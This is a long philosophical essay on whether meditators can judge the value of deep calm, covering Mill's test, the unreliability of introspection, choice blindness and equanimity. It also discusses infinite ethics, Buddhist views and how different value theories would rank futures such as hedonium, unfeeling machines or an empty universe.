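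People use this method all the time, for example when they ask a friend who has lived in two cities which one is better. It also explains why the satisfied fool's opinion counts for less than Socrates's, since the fool knows only his own side of the question. By this standard Theo, who has known both joy and calm, seems a better judge than Mira.

But Mill had to explain why some people love poetry when young and later care only for comfort, since they have known both pleasures and chosen what he considered the lower one. He replied that they had first lost their capacity for the higher pleasure, a capacity he called "a very tender plant". He doubted that anyone who had "remained equally susceptible" to both kinds had ever knowingly and calmly preferred the lower. So someone who can no longer enjoy one of the pleasures is not a competent judge.

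This condition excludes Theo too. He remembers delighting in his daughter but no longer does, so his preference for calm is like a preference for comfort in someone who has lost the ability to enjoy poetry. The condition may also exclude many of the most experienced contemplatives, because their training aims to change how they respond to ordinary pleasures. A monk who has come to see family life as an entanglement remembers what it was like, but he is no longer as open to enjoying it.

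Theo may not be able to say when he stopped being a fair judge. Carel and Kidd (2019) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that many transformative experiences arise gradually. Love often develops this way. No single coffee or dinner changes much, but after thirty years two people may be unable to imagine life apart.

The people best placed to compare deep calm with ordinary joy might be those who can enter that calm and still laugh with their children an hour later. Such people probably exist, since the jhanas are temporary and many who practise them have jobs and families. A contemplative may object that these people know only the shallower states. But if knowing the calm fully means losing one's openness to joy, nobody is competent to compare the two, and Mill's test cannot settle which is better. The test also cannot be used to judge cessation, because there is no experience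 to be acquainted with.

So Theo has a point when he says Mira can't weigh his calm against joy, but he may not be able to either.

### Looking at more states of mind

In *Just Look at the Thing* (2022), an essay on his blog Qualia Computing, Andrés Gómez Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute says he thinks ethicists have mostly speculated about value without examining it in detail. He compares this to biology, recalling a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman said that biologists could answer many basic questions if they had a microscope good enough to "just look at the thing". He also argues that an ethical theory must make sense of extreme states, such as those caused by the psychedelic drug DMT, just as a theory of physics must hold outside room temperature.

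The range of conscious states is wide. In *A Consensus Taxonomy of Altered Nonordinary States of Consciousness* (2025), an international group of experts compared judgements over several rounds and identified eight distinct kinds of altered state, some with subdivisions. But most arguments about pleasure rely on examples such as baths, meals and headaches.

Unusual states can also refute general claims. Against the view that suffering matters only because it happens to a being with a felt sense of self, Gómez Emilsson replies that people who lose that sense may be in bliss or in misery. If their reports are accurate, an experience can be dreadful without seeming to belong to anybody, and a philosopher who considered only ordinary pains could not have discovered this. Gómez Emilsson's claim that ethics has drawn on too few states is therefore the easiest of the three to accept.

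But it supports less than he wants. Biologists who looked through Feynman's microscope would see the structure they were asking about, and could ask a colleague to check. A person who takes DMT may discover a pleasure she had not known was possible, but that doesn't settle whether the world should contain more of it. The MIND Foundation makes a similar point in calling for an ethics of consciousness, which must add judgements about which states people should pursue and what they should give up for them.

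Gómez Emilsson's account of personal identity shows how much introspection leaves open. He argues, partly from physics, that no person lasts from birth to death, and that either each moment of experience is a separate being or everyone is the same consciousness. He thinks the first view makes it easier to defend giving priority to preventing suffering, because later happiness cannot compensate a being that no longer exists. On the second view, he sees a possible case for caring about average rather than total happiness. Yet he says it may be impossible to decide between the two views. By his account, a woman who felt at one with all living things on DMT might still not know which is true, even though she had examined the question as closely as anyone could from experience.

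Extreme states are also harder to report accurately. Gómez Emilsson admits that it can be remarkably difficult to say how pleasant or unpleasant a very exotic experience was. In Qualia Computing's *Reflections on The Science of Consciousness Conference 2024*, he grants that an open-minded conference attracts some people with "somewhat flaky epistemology", but thinks the wider evidence is worth it because a complete theory must explain every experience. He is right that it must, but we can explain an experience without believing what it seemed to reveal. For example, a theory of dreams can explain a dream of flying even though the dreamer never flew.

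### How badly people observe their own minds

Everything so far assumes that people can describe their own experience accurately. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that they often can't, even when they are calm and attend carefully to their current experience.

Schwitzgebel's clearest case is vision. Most people he asks say they see a broad area sharply at any one time, such as a square foot of desk. But the eye picks out fine detail only within about one or two degrees of the centre of gaze, roughly the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. People can test this by taking a playing card from a deck without looking at it, fixing their eyes on a point ahead, and moving the card slowly in from the side. Most are astonished at how close to the centre it must come before they can read it. He suspects that people look directly at each object as they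 ask themselves whether it is clear, and then conclude that all the objects were clear at once.

The card test measures eyesight rather than experience, and people's experience could be clear even where their eyesight is poor, because the brain might fill in the blurred areas. Schwitzgebel's further evidence is that most people who practise attending to the edges of their vision change their minds and say that only a tiny, shifting area is clear. They must have been wrong either before or after changing their minds, and he thinks the mistake is large in either case.

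Experts do no better when they introspect on thinking. In 2002 a group of philosophers of mind spent a week of a summer seminar discussing whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond mental images, inner speech and emotions. At the end, 17 said it does and 8 disagreed. Unless the two groups have very different minds, some of them were mistaken about their own everyday experience.

It also isn't obvious to Schwitzgebel whether joy has a single, distinctive feel or is sometimes a thrill, sometimes a warmth in the chest and sometimes a sense of expansion. This uncertainty is a problem for Rawlette, whose hedonism depends on all pleasures sharing a felt quality. Schwitzgebel doubts that people even know which activities they enjoy. When his wife says he seems angry about the dishes, he looks inward and finds no anger, but he is usually wrong.

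He grants that it is hard to go badly wrong about a vivid pain or a bright colour in the centre of view. Severe agony is vivid, so a hedonist can trust a patient who screams with a kidney stone, while having less confidence in a man who says his evening of quiet contentment was slightly better than his wife's evening of cheerful conversation. Meditators' reports fall between these cases, because a deep jhana may be vivid but the difference between equanimity and mild pleasure is subtle.

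Rik Peels defends introspection against some of the experimental evidence. In experiments on inattentional blindness and change blindness, people miss obvious things in front of them. Peels argues that these experiments either don't test beliefs formed by introspection or don't show that it is unreliable. His reply does not remove the disagreement among the 25 philosophers. But in Schwitzgebel's vision case, people seem to have corrected their mistake by looking inward more carefully, which suggests that a better method could make introspection more reliable.

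### Explaining a choice that one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the face they found more attractive. Each participant made 15 choices and was asked to explain six of them. Before three of those explanations, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen.

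Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at once and 26% in all. Anyone who caught one swap became suspicious, so the researchers also calculated the rate without the trials that followed a first detection, which lowered the total to 20.4%. In the other 79.6% of cases, people explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down, and their explanations were much like the ones they gave for real choices. This failure to notice is called choice blindness, and Gabriel Vogel found that it persists even when experimenters tell people to look out for false feedback.

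Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with one change. For some choices, the experimenter handed back the photograph face down and interviewed the participant about the choice before going on. The method, now usually called the microphenomenological interview, works like this:

1. The interviewer asks about one particular occasion, such as the choice the person has just made, and not about how they usually choose.
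2. She helps the person to relive it by asking what they were seeing, hearing and feeling as it began.
3. She watches for signs that this is working. The person may say "I", speak more slowly and look away into empty space.
4. She asks how the choice unfolded. If the person starts to justify it or to talk in generalities, she leads them back to the occasion.

With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. Without it, they did about as badly as the people in the original 2005 experiment. The fairest comparison is with the 2005 participants who had unlimited time, because Petitmengin also let people take as long as they liked over each choice. That 2005 group detected 28%.

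This is a large improvement, but the interview may have worked more simply than Petitmengin suggests. The guided participants spent time recalling the chosen face before they saw the swapped one, whereas the others were looking at the wrong face when they began to explain. Better memory of the face could explain many of the detections, even if people still explained their choice poorly. The result does show that a person who confabulates when asked "why?" may remember much more when asked patiently about what happened.

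For Theo, the original finding is the more worrying one. He is sure that he prefers calm to joy and can give reasons, but people can give fluent reasons for preferences they never had. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether such reversals last. When participants chose between the same faces again, they were more likely to pick the one they had first rejected if a card trick had made them think they had chosen it. If a teacher tells students after each retreat that they found the silence more satisfying than their usual pleasures, some may come to prefer silence partly because they believe they already did.

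### Neurophenomenology and trained observers

In 1996 the biologist Francisco Varela proposed neurophenomenology, hoping to make first-person reports more useful to science. Researchers combine disciplined descriptions of experience with brain measurements and use each to correct the other. Suppose a meditator says that the edges of her body blur and then her sense of being in a particular place fades. The researchers can look for two successive changes in her brain activity. If they find three, they can go back and ask her whether anything happened in between.

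Lutz, Abdoun and colleagues report in *An Overview of Neurophenomenological Approaches to Meditation* that ordinary mindfulness questionnaires had done poorly. In some studies, binge drinkers and opioid users scored as high on mindfulness as healthy people or even experienced meditators, perhaps because people without training misunderstood the questions. Researchers therefore turned to long interviews, which describe a few experiences in detail, and to brief repeated ratings, which cover many experiences in less detail.

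One team interviewed novice and expert meditators about how they usually deal with pain. Most novices treated it as something physical to avoid, suppress or control. Most experts used it to understand their own suffering and to feel compassion for others. The researchers sorted the answers into five groups, and a person's group predicted how they later described pain in an experiment, so the answers reflected something consistent about these people. But the experts had learned from their teachers how a meditator is supposed to relate to pain, and this could have shaped both their interview answers and their later descriptions.

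In another study, 53 experienced practitioners rated many aspects of their meditation during a ten-day retreat, after 90 minutes of training in how to use the questionnaire. Relaxation and mental ease rose steadily. Attention became more stable early on, while equanimity improved only later. Five people struggled, especially in the last few days. The retreat moved from concentration to open monitoring, so equanimity may have improved late because the practice changed or because it takes longer to develop. The pattern also fitted a theory of mindfulness that some of the same researchers had proposed, which is encouraging unless participants already expected that pattern.

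A more direct test compares what meditators report with something an experimenter can measure. Khalsa and colleagues (2008), in *Interoceptive awareness in experienced meditators*, asked Tibetan Buddhist and Kundalini meditators to detect their own heartbeats at rest. The meditators were no better at this than non-meditators, but they rated their performance higher and found the task easier. Fox and colleagues (2012), in *Meditation experience predicts introspective accuracy*, found a more encouraging result. They asked people with between 1 and 15,000 hours of practice to rate how sensitive 20 parts of the body felt during a body scan. The ratings of more experienced meditators corresponded more closely to known differences in sensitivity between those parts.

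Fox compared these ratings with averages from earlier research on other people, so a meditator could have scored well by knowing that fingertips are more sensitive than backs. Few meditators practise finding their pulse, so those who fail at it may still observe other things well. Together, the studies suggest that training may improve accuracy about what people practise observing, and that it can raise confidence where accuracy has not improved. In 2007, Schwitzgebel saw no robust scientific support for the hope that training could largely protect people from error, and this later evidence adds only a little support.

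Experimenters can't check a report of bliss against an independent measurement, as Khalsa did with reports of heartbeats. If a report correlates with a particular pattern of brain activity, the meditator is probably responding to something real, but she may still be describing it inaccurately.

### From "this felt perfect" to "there is no self"

Theo may come back from his retreat saying that a moment felt perfect, that this is what matters in life, and that there is no self. He may feel equally sure of all three claims, but they need different kinds of support.

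He is most credible when he says how the moment felt. If he means that nothing seemed missing, he is reporting something vivid and simple, and the main danger is that he remembers it as better than it was. He is less credible if he means that no experience could be better, because that compares the moment with experiences he has never had. Similarly, a person who has eaten only one excellent meal can say that she wanted nothing more, but she has no basis for calling it the best meal possible.

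The claim that this calm is what matters goes further, and it faces Carlsmith's objection that knowing how a state feels doesn't settle its value. A follower of Scheler would reply that feeling can reveal value directly, but would then have to explain why Mira's joy in her daughter reveals a different value. Kammerer would be more sceptical, since he distrusts introspection even about whether pain is bad.

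The evidence for "there is no self" is weaker still. Theo looked for a self and didn't find one, but failing to find something is good evidence only if the search would probably have found it. Eight philosophers looked for a distinctive feel of thinking and didn't find it, so either they missed it or the other 17 imagined it. Contemplatives also draw opposite conclusions from similar experiences. When the sense of self drops away, a Buddhist may say it was an illusion, while an Advaitin may say that the false self has gone and revealed the true one. If Theo had studied with an Advaitin, he might have remembered much the same experiences but drawn a different conclusion about the self. He could still be right that there is no self, as Metzinger thinks on scientific grounds, but the retreat alone can't establish it.

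The philosopher and meditation teacher Rick Repetti (2025), in *Prolegomenon to a Philosophy of Meditation*, is much more willing to draw conclusions about reality. He had an out-of-body experience at the end of his first yoga class, and many other extraordinary experiences followed. He calls people who make such explorations "ontonauts", explorers of what exists, and he believes research has shown that psychic phenomena are real. An experience of floating near the ceiling is good evidence that people can feel as if they have left their bodies. To show that they really have left, they would need to learn something they couldn't have learned from the floor, such as a number someone else had hidden on top of a cupboard.

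### Telling insight from changed values

Repetti also says that he had a vision of a luminous universe of ideas years before he read of something similar in the ancient philosopher Proclus. If so, Proclus's doctrine cannot have suggested the vision, although reading it later may have changed how he remembers it. Reports from people who had no teaching, or whose teachers had told them to expect something else, are better evidence than reports that match what a retreat promised. Vogel also found that prior beliefs affect whether people accept false feedback about themselves, so a meditator who believes that calm is the highest good may be slow to notice that he is bored.

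Selection is a separate problem. Suppose 100 people take up an intensive practice and 40 are still practising ten years later. If 36 of those 40 say it gave them the best thing in their lives, and 6 of the 60 who stopped say the same, a survey of current practitioners will show 90% approval, but the figure for everyone who began is 42%. The people who left may have given up too early, as their former teachers may say, or found that the practice didn't suit them, and a researcher can't tell which without asking them.

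Even a complete survey could mislead. In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines that you are deciding whether to become a vampire, and that all your friends and relatives already have. They tell you that it is fabulous and that you can't understand it until you are one. Since all of them became vampires and none dropped out, selection doesn't explain their enthusiasm. But becoming a vampire may simply make people like being one, in which case their tastes have changed and they haven't discovered anything.

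Bykvist describes the difficulty this creates for someone making the choice, who must decide whether to consult her present self or her future self. Before the retreat, Theo would have been horrified to learn that he would stop feeling joy at the sight of his daughter, but now he doesn't mind. He knows more about calm than he did then but cares less about what he has lost, so neither his earlier nor his later judgment should obviously override the other.

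Some changes are easier to recognise as insight. If Theo says that he used to reach for his phone whenever his daughter began to talk, Mira can confirm it, and he has learned something true about himself. In *Familiar transformative experiences*, Petronella Randell (2023) argues that a change in perspective or social surroundings can let people appreciate parts of a familiar experience that they had missed. If Theo now hears more in his daughter's chatter than he used to, and can point it out to Mira, he also seems to have gained understanding. That seems less likely if he notices less in the chatter and has only stopped minding it.

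Theo could also stop going on retreats for a year. If his joy returned and he could still enter the calm, he would be much closer to the judge Mill wanted. If he then still preferred the calm, Mira would take that preference seriously. But he may refuse, because he no longer wants the joy back.

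## Whether good experience should be maximised, and what future each view prefers

Even if Theo is right that the calm he found on retreat is the best experience a person can have, that alone doesn't show that a civilisation should turn as much matter as it can into calm minds. Mira could be glad for him, and might try a retreat herself, without accepting that goal.

### What a maximiser has to add

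Imagine a charity that can afford one of two projects. It can teach 100 living people to reach Theo's calm, or it can build 1,000 artificial minds that are calm from the start. Someone who wants as much calm as possible will choose the artificial minds, but she is relying on three claims besides the claim that calm is good:

1. All good experiences lie on a single scale of value, so enough calm makes up for any loss of friendship or music.
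2. The good in separate lives adds up, so 1,000 calm minds contain ten times as much of it as 100.
3. Creating a being with a good life counts for as much as improving an existing life by the same amount.

She also needs a rule that she should choose the largest total. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) similarly divides such theories into a rule about what has value and rules about where to count it, how to add it up and how to choose. Someone can therefore replace pleasure with calm in the first rule and still maximise.

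Scheler would reject the single scale because he ranks beauty and holiness above pleasure. Brentano accepts it in principle but knows no way to apply it. People who care about average welfare reject simple addition, since doubling the number of equally calm minds leaves the average unchanged. Husserl at first said people should always do the most good they could, but he came to think that love can give someone a duty that a greater good elsewhere doesn't override. On that later view, a father could accept the charity's calculations and still spend his money on his own daughter's treatment.

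The claim about creating new beings has the most opponents. Many people accept what philosophers call the Asymmetry. *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* explains it as the view that creating a miserable life is bad, but creating a happy one is not good, except through its effects on others. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that if creating a life of suffering is bad, creating a flourishing one should be good. A defender of the Asymmetry can reply that a child born into agony exists and suffers, whereas a couple who decide against having a happy child leave nobody worse off. MacAskill can answer that the happy child, if born, would have every reason to be glad. Both points are true, so the dispute is about whether something can be good if nobody would be worse off without it.

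Gloor thinks that creating happy beings is never valuable in itself. He usually lets people's goals override tranquilism, but he doubts that goals are a good guide to creating people. Someone could deliberately create a person who would prefer infinite suffering to not existing, and who would therefore approve of having been created.

### A calm that carried no urge to spread

In *Notes on equanimity from the inside*, Stefan Torges (2026) describes how, halfway through his second ten-day meditation retreat, he reached a depth of equanimity he had never known. His back hurt, and that was somehow okay. He found equanimity "unmistakably preferable" to the bliss and joy he had felt earlier in the retreat, though not because it was more positive in the same way. Bliss had made him want more, whereas in equanimity he felt no urge to spread the state and no loss when it ended.

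Torges thinks equanimity poses a problem for hedonism. A hedonist could call it an unusual kind of pleasure, but if equanimity is better than bliss, Torges would expect it to make him want to fill the world with it, as bliss had, and it did not. While in the state, he also found that judging the world as better or worse made little sense, because nothing seemed to need changing.

His preference is some evidence that people can rank a state above bliss without finding it more pleasant. The missing urge is weaker evidence, because people's urge for more of an experience does not always match how good it is. Teo Ajantaival, who defends minimalist views of wellbeing, commented on Torges's account that bliss does not make him want to spread it either. The urge can also occur without any pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes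 an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose and another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

Addiction is an unusual case. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, wanting normally goes with how rewarding something is, and the two separate mainly when drugs, illness or experimenters interfere with the brain's dopamine systems. If someone doesn't want to eat a good meal again, that is a reason to doubt that she enjoyed it. But a silent retreat is also unusual, because it trains people to let go of wanting.

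Torges also reports that during the meditation he saw images of all his friends dying horribly and watched without distress, which counts more heavily against the inference. If the missing urge showed that equanimity is not worth spreading, his lack of distress would show that his friends are not worth saving, and he does not believe that. More likely, the state quietens urges of every kind, including those a person has good reason to act on.

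In an early Buddhist story, awakening is worth spreading, but attaining it does not make the Buddha want to spread it. In the *Ayacana Sutta*, translated by Thanissaro, the newly awakened Buddha inclines to "dwelling at ease" instead of teaching. The god Brahmā Sahampati begs him to teach, because some people have only a little dust in their eyes and would understand. Out of compassion, the Buddha looks over the world, sees that there are such people, and agrees.

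In the discourse, the Buddha is reluctant to teach because people are attached to pleasure and teaching those who could not understand would be tiresome. A traditional explanation in Dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya* adds that he was waiting for Brahmā to ask, so that people who revered the god would want to listen. Olds, introducing another translation of the *Ayacana Sutta*, suggests instead that the Buddha's attainment was free of desire, while teaching is an act based on desire. Only Olds's explanation closely matches what Torges felt. In all three explanations, though, the Buddha found his reason to teach by considering other people's needs.

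A reader of *Notes on equanimity from the inside* on LessWrong asked why judgements made in one state of mind should override those made in others. He has had moments when he felt okay with the idea of his own death, but at other times he strongly prefers to live. He jokes that if states were weighted by how long they last, equanimity would count for very little. Duration is a poor test, since a man who is drunk six days a week does not judge best on those six days. But the reader is right that we need some reason to trust a state's judgements besides the fact that it feels clear.

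Equanimity may also have drawbacks that are hard to notice while you are in that state. Dawn Drescher, another commenter, interviewed a woman who has always lived in such a state and who reports trouble making decisions, a worse memory and difficulty relating to others. Drescher spent much of 2025 feeling equanimous and loved it, then chose to become more driven again.

Torges does not know whether the change in his outlook was wisdom or confusion. He still wants more beings to experience equanimity and still wants to work towards that skilfully, though the project now feels "less tight". He does therefore have a reason to spread equanimity, but he found it outside the state itself.

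### A vow to save numberless beings

Mahāyāna Buddhists make a much larger commitment than Torges does. The first of the bodhisattva's vows is "Beings are numberless; I vow to save them." If there are infinitely many beings, saving a finite number leaves the total suffering unchanged. The Buddhists who took the vow do not seem to have worried about this, so Baker doubts that they were trying to improve a total.

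Happiness raises the same problem. Bostrom points out that if a universe contains infinitely many happy lives and infinitely many unhappy ones, nobody can do enough good or harm to change either total, and the sum of the two is undefined.

He calls the result infinitarian paralysis. A classical utilitarian who accepts ordinary arithmetic would have to say that ending world hunger and causing a famine are equally good choices. She cannot avoid this conclusion by valuing calm or knowledge instead of pleasure, because an infinite universe would probably contain infinite amounts of those too. Pointing out that the universe may be finite doesn't solve the problem either. Cosmologists have evidence that it is infinite, and even a small chance of an infinite total makes the expected totals infinite.

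A bodhisattva who helps others out of compassion has reason to do so even if total suffering never falls, just as a nurse has reason to treat the next patient even if new patients never stop arriving.

Baker's argument is weaker if maximisers can find a way to compare worlds with infinitely many beings, and several philosophers have tried. Bostrom discusses a rule from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan for comparing two worlds that contain the same beings. One world is better if any finite group can be enlarged until its total welfare is higher in that world, and stays higher however many more beings we include. Suppose the beings in the first world have welfare of −1, −1, −1 and so on for ever, and those in the second have 0, −1, −1 and so on. Every finite group that includes the first being has higher total welfare in the second world, so by this rule freeing that being was an improvement.

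*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes giving such totals exact sizes using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that behave much like ordinary ones. If ω is a particular infinite number, the first world has a total of −ω and the second has −ω + 1, which is larger. But the answer can depend on the order of counting. To count beings scattered through infinite space, one has to pick a starting point and work outwards, and the universe has no obvious one.

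An infinite number of individuals also poses a problem for the bodhisattva's vow, which is supposed to cover everyone alike. According to *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026), a rational person who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals must care about some of them more than others. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that uncertainty about the future can also leave impartial, additive theories unable to rank any option above another, but that a strong enough extension of expected value theory may solve this problem.

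Some repair of this kind seems necessary on any theory. *On infinite ethics*, an essay by Carlsmith, describes God choosing between an infinite heaven and an infinite hell, and nobody thinks he should be indifferent. So a maximiser may be able to take the vow after all. Baker's point is better as evidence about what Buddhists had in mind, since people who aimed to improve a total would probably have worried about whether this was possible.

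The textual dispute has also narrowed. In *Honing in on a disagreement* (2023), Lele looks back on a debate with Goodman about whether Śāntideva was a utilitarian. Goodman conceded that Śāntideva cannot be equated with the modern utilitarian Peter Singer. Garfield grants that Śāntideva's verses compare one person's happiness with that of all beings, but says the comparison is meant to motivate readers to give up their own interests. A fundraiser might make the same comparison without believing that donors should maximise anything.

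### Whether Buddhists would want trillions of new lives

On the total view, the best future might be a civilisation of trillions of happy people spread across many star systems. Baker doubts that Buddhists would want this. They seek to end dukkha, so they would find it strange to create new beings so that they too could overcome suffering. He expects Buddhists to hope that everyone who already exists will awaken, and perhaps that space-age bodhisattvas will try to help aliens.

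Doctors take a similar attitude to disease, since they want to cure existing patients but do not want more patients. But on Baker's optimistic reading, a world of awakened beings is good and an empty one is neutral. A maximiser can then ask why we should not create beings who are awakened from the start. Baker could appeal to the Asymmetry, or say that we have reason to appreciate some goods but no reason to create more of them. He needs some such reply, because the claim that Buddhists would find the idea alien does not explain why they would be right.

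Belief in rebirth makes the question less pressing. Traditional Buddhists usually see a newborn as continuing an earlier life, so in their view parents give an existing being another chance to awaken. The question is harder for modern Buddhists who think each birth starts someone new.

Baker sees more agreement about changing the minds that already exist. Buddhists do not believe in a sacred human essence, and he thinks they should welcome brain stimulation during meditation if it helps people see through the illusion of self. So a Buddhist might accept redesigning minds as radically as Pearce proposes without wanting to fill the galaxy with them.

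### The empty universe

A universe without minds contains no suffering, so a strong pessimist thinks no universe could be better. A tranquilist must agree if he considers unconsciousness as good as contentment, adds up cravings across beings, and counts no other value. On these views, an empty universe is better than one with a billion delighted people, one of whom is bothered by a slightly tight shoe, because no amount of delight can make up for that discomfort.

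Many philosophers treat this as a refutation. In 1958, R. N. Smart raised a version of the objection against negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only reduce suffering. He argued that, on this view, a ruler who could painlessly destroy humanity would have a duty to do so. Strong pessimism has a similar consequence. Baker calls it the "null-bomb implication" and rejected strong pessimism because of it.

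Gloor accepts that there is "a sense in which" an empty world is better than one with many happy beings and a few suffering ones, but here too he lets people's goals override tranquilism. This is a good answer to the worry about killing, but it does not help with the choice between starting a happy civilisation and leaving a planet bare, because no people exist yet whose goals could count. In that case Gloor accepts the conclusion and says that every theory of population has some counterintuitive results.

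Another reply is that traditional utilitarianism faces a similar objection. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, points out that it would allow someone to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings. Hedonium would be an obvious replacement. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, the critic Johan Gustafsson agrees that many familiar objections apply to both classical and negative utilitarianism, so he looks for new ones that apply only to the negative version. The *Reply* argues that classical utilitarianism faces similar objections, and worse ones.

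This is an effective answer to a classical utilitarian, but not to someone who thinks that killing wrongs the victims whatever comes afterwards, or to a pluralist who regards both the bomb and the hedonium as disasters.

Minimalists also suspect that people favour the world they are used to, so they suggest asking whether we would create a world from nothing, not whether we would end it. Many people would hesitate to create a world where one person is tortured for years so that the others can be blissful, so the change of question matters in that case. It matters much less if the world's only flaw is a tight shoe, because most people would still create it. Attachment to the familiar therefore cannot fully explain why people wouldn't end such a world. The comparison supports giving priority to terrible suffering, but not the claim that joy is worth nothing.

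Minimalists add that, in practice, violence would be a terrible way to pursue their aims. An attempt to end all life would probably fail, provoke conflict and leave the survivors less willing to cooperate in preventing suffering. This gives anyone with such views a strong reason to be peaceful. A critic can accept this and still object that a theory should not have to rely on the likelihood of failure to rule out violence.

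### Five futures compared

Using each view to rank the same five futures makes the disagreements easier to see. In the first, hedonium fills the accessible universe with bliss that contains no craving. The second is a vast and varied civilisation whose people are mostly happy but also grieve, strive and long for things. The third is a much smaller population of awakened people who live quietly together, free of craving. In the fourth, machines make discoveries, form alliances and carry out plans, but feel nothing. The fifth has no minds at all.

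Most of the writers concerned have not discussed these five futures, so the rankings are inferences from their theories.

| View | Ranking, from best to worst | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Hedonium; varied civilisation; peaceful population; machines and emptiness equal | Only pleasure and pain count, and they add up |
| Tranquilism with no other values | Hedonium, peaceful population, machines and emptiness equal; varied civilisation last | Only craving counts, and having no experience is as good as contentment |
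| Strongly pessimistic Buddhism | Peaceful population, machines and emptiness equal; hedonium and varied civilisation below them | Only dukkha counts, and an unawakened mind has some even in bliss |
| Baker's optimistic Buddhism | Peaceful population; hedonium and varied civilisation, if their good outweighs their dukkha; machines and emptiness equal | Being conscious and free of dukkha is good, and not just neutral |
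| Scheler's ranking of values | Varied civilisation; peaceful population; hedonium; emptiness. The place of the machines is unclear | Love, beauty and holiness are higher than pleasure |
| Pluralism that requires consciousness | Varied civilisation; peaceful population; hedonium; machines and emptiness equal | Friendship and knowledge matter greatly, but only to beings that can feel |
| Pluralism that does not | Varied civilisation and machines, in either order; peaceful population; hedonium; emptiness | Friendship and knowledge can benefit a being that feels nothing |

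Some of these rankings could change with the details. A pluralist who adds up value would put hedonium first if there were enough of it, unless she gave other goods very great weight. Scheler might prefer the peaceful population if its members were devout. Aquinas's ranking would depend on whether anybody in these futures comes to see God, and Metzinger's on whether the people in them remain free to choose their own states of mind.

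The tranquilist row is the strangest because it ranks boundless bliss, quiet contentment, busy machines and nothing at all equally. Gloor would not defend this as a complete judgement, since he allows other values to matter, but any preference among these four futures would have to come from those other values.

Ranking third or higher on every view doesn't by itself make the peaceful population a sensible compromise, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than the next. In the earlier example of rich and simple minds, a utilitarian who settled for rich minds gave up 95% of the pleasure, and she might lose far more by settling for the peaceful population, her third choice. She would not think this loss was made up for by the fact that it comes first or second on most of the other views.

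### Which disagreements matter most to someone who is unsure

The two kinds of pluralist differ mainly over how to rank the machines' future. It comes joint last if only beings that can feel can have good lives, but is a contender for first if unfeeling beings can have them too. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists philosophers on both sides. Some tie moral standing to consciousness, while others base it on desires or agency that might exist without consciousness.

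Shelly Kagan supports the second side with a story about robots on another planet who have families, art and politics but no feelings. A scientist from Earth captures a small one to dissect it, and its mother runs up and begs the scientist to stop. Most people would probably hesitate to go ahead. But they may hesitate because they cannot quite believe that the mother feels nothing, in which case the story is a better argument for caution than for the idea that unfeeling robots matter.

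Some researchers argue that the value of consciousness is a pivotal question because most minds in the distant future may be digital. Computers are easier to copy than people and can run in places where people would die. If all these minds are conscious, the question hardly matters in practice. If many are not, people might fill the universe with minds that seem to flourish but have no welfare, and lose nearly everything of value. Or they might wrongly decide that only conscious minds count, and neglect or mistreat vast numbers of non-conscious beings whose lives can go badly.

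The same researchers doubt that later generations will find a decisive argument, since the dispute seems to rest on a basic intuition. That intuition could also shift for poor reasons. For example, companies may want customers to grow attached to digital companions without worrying about harming them, and could encourage any view of consciousness that suits that aim.

A person who is unsure which theory is right might give each one a probability and maximise the expected total. Her decision then tends to follow whichever theory assigns the largest values, even if she thinks it unlikely. In the earlier example, a 10% chance that simple minds felt anything was enough to favour them over rich ones. In the same way, she might fill the future with unfeeling minds while thinking it 90% likely that they have no welfare.

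She would do better to begin with what most of the views agree on. Hedonists, tranquilists, Buddhists and pluralists all have reason to prevent agony in beings that desperately want it to stop. They disagree about whether to build hedonium, but nobody has to decide that now.

She could also avoid steps that cannot be undone. A civilisation that stays varied for another thousand years can still choose bliss or quiet later. It loses that choice if it turns itself into hedonium, hands everything to unfeeling machines or dies out. Waiting has a different drawback on each theory. For a classical utilitarian it is the bliss lost in the meantime, and for a tranquilist it is the cravings that continue. But both could be wrong about what is valuable, and a delay gives people time to find out.

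If a decision becomes necessary, different regions could follow different views. A utilitarian would lose very little value under Pearce's suggestion of leaving people an island and starting the hedonium elsewhere. A tranquilist would not object to distant bliss without craving, but would see no reason to create it. Scheler's followers would regret the loss of the friendships and art that the same matter could have supported, but they would keep their own.

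Research could settle some of her doubts, but people disagree about which kind to support. *Why I don't prioritize consciousness research* argues that many academic centres already study consciousness, while none focuses mainly on reducing suffering impartially through better values and political frameworks. That is a good reason to give consciousness research lower priority for someone whose main concern is suffering that everyone already recognises. Someone deciding whether to create a trillion digital minds would also need to know whether those minds feel anything, which she could not learn from better political frameworks.
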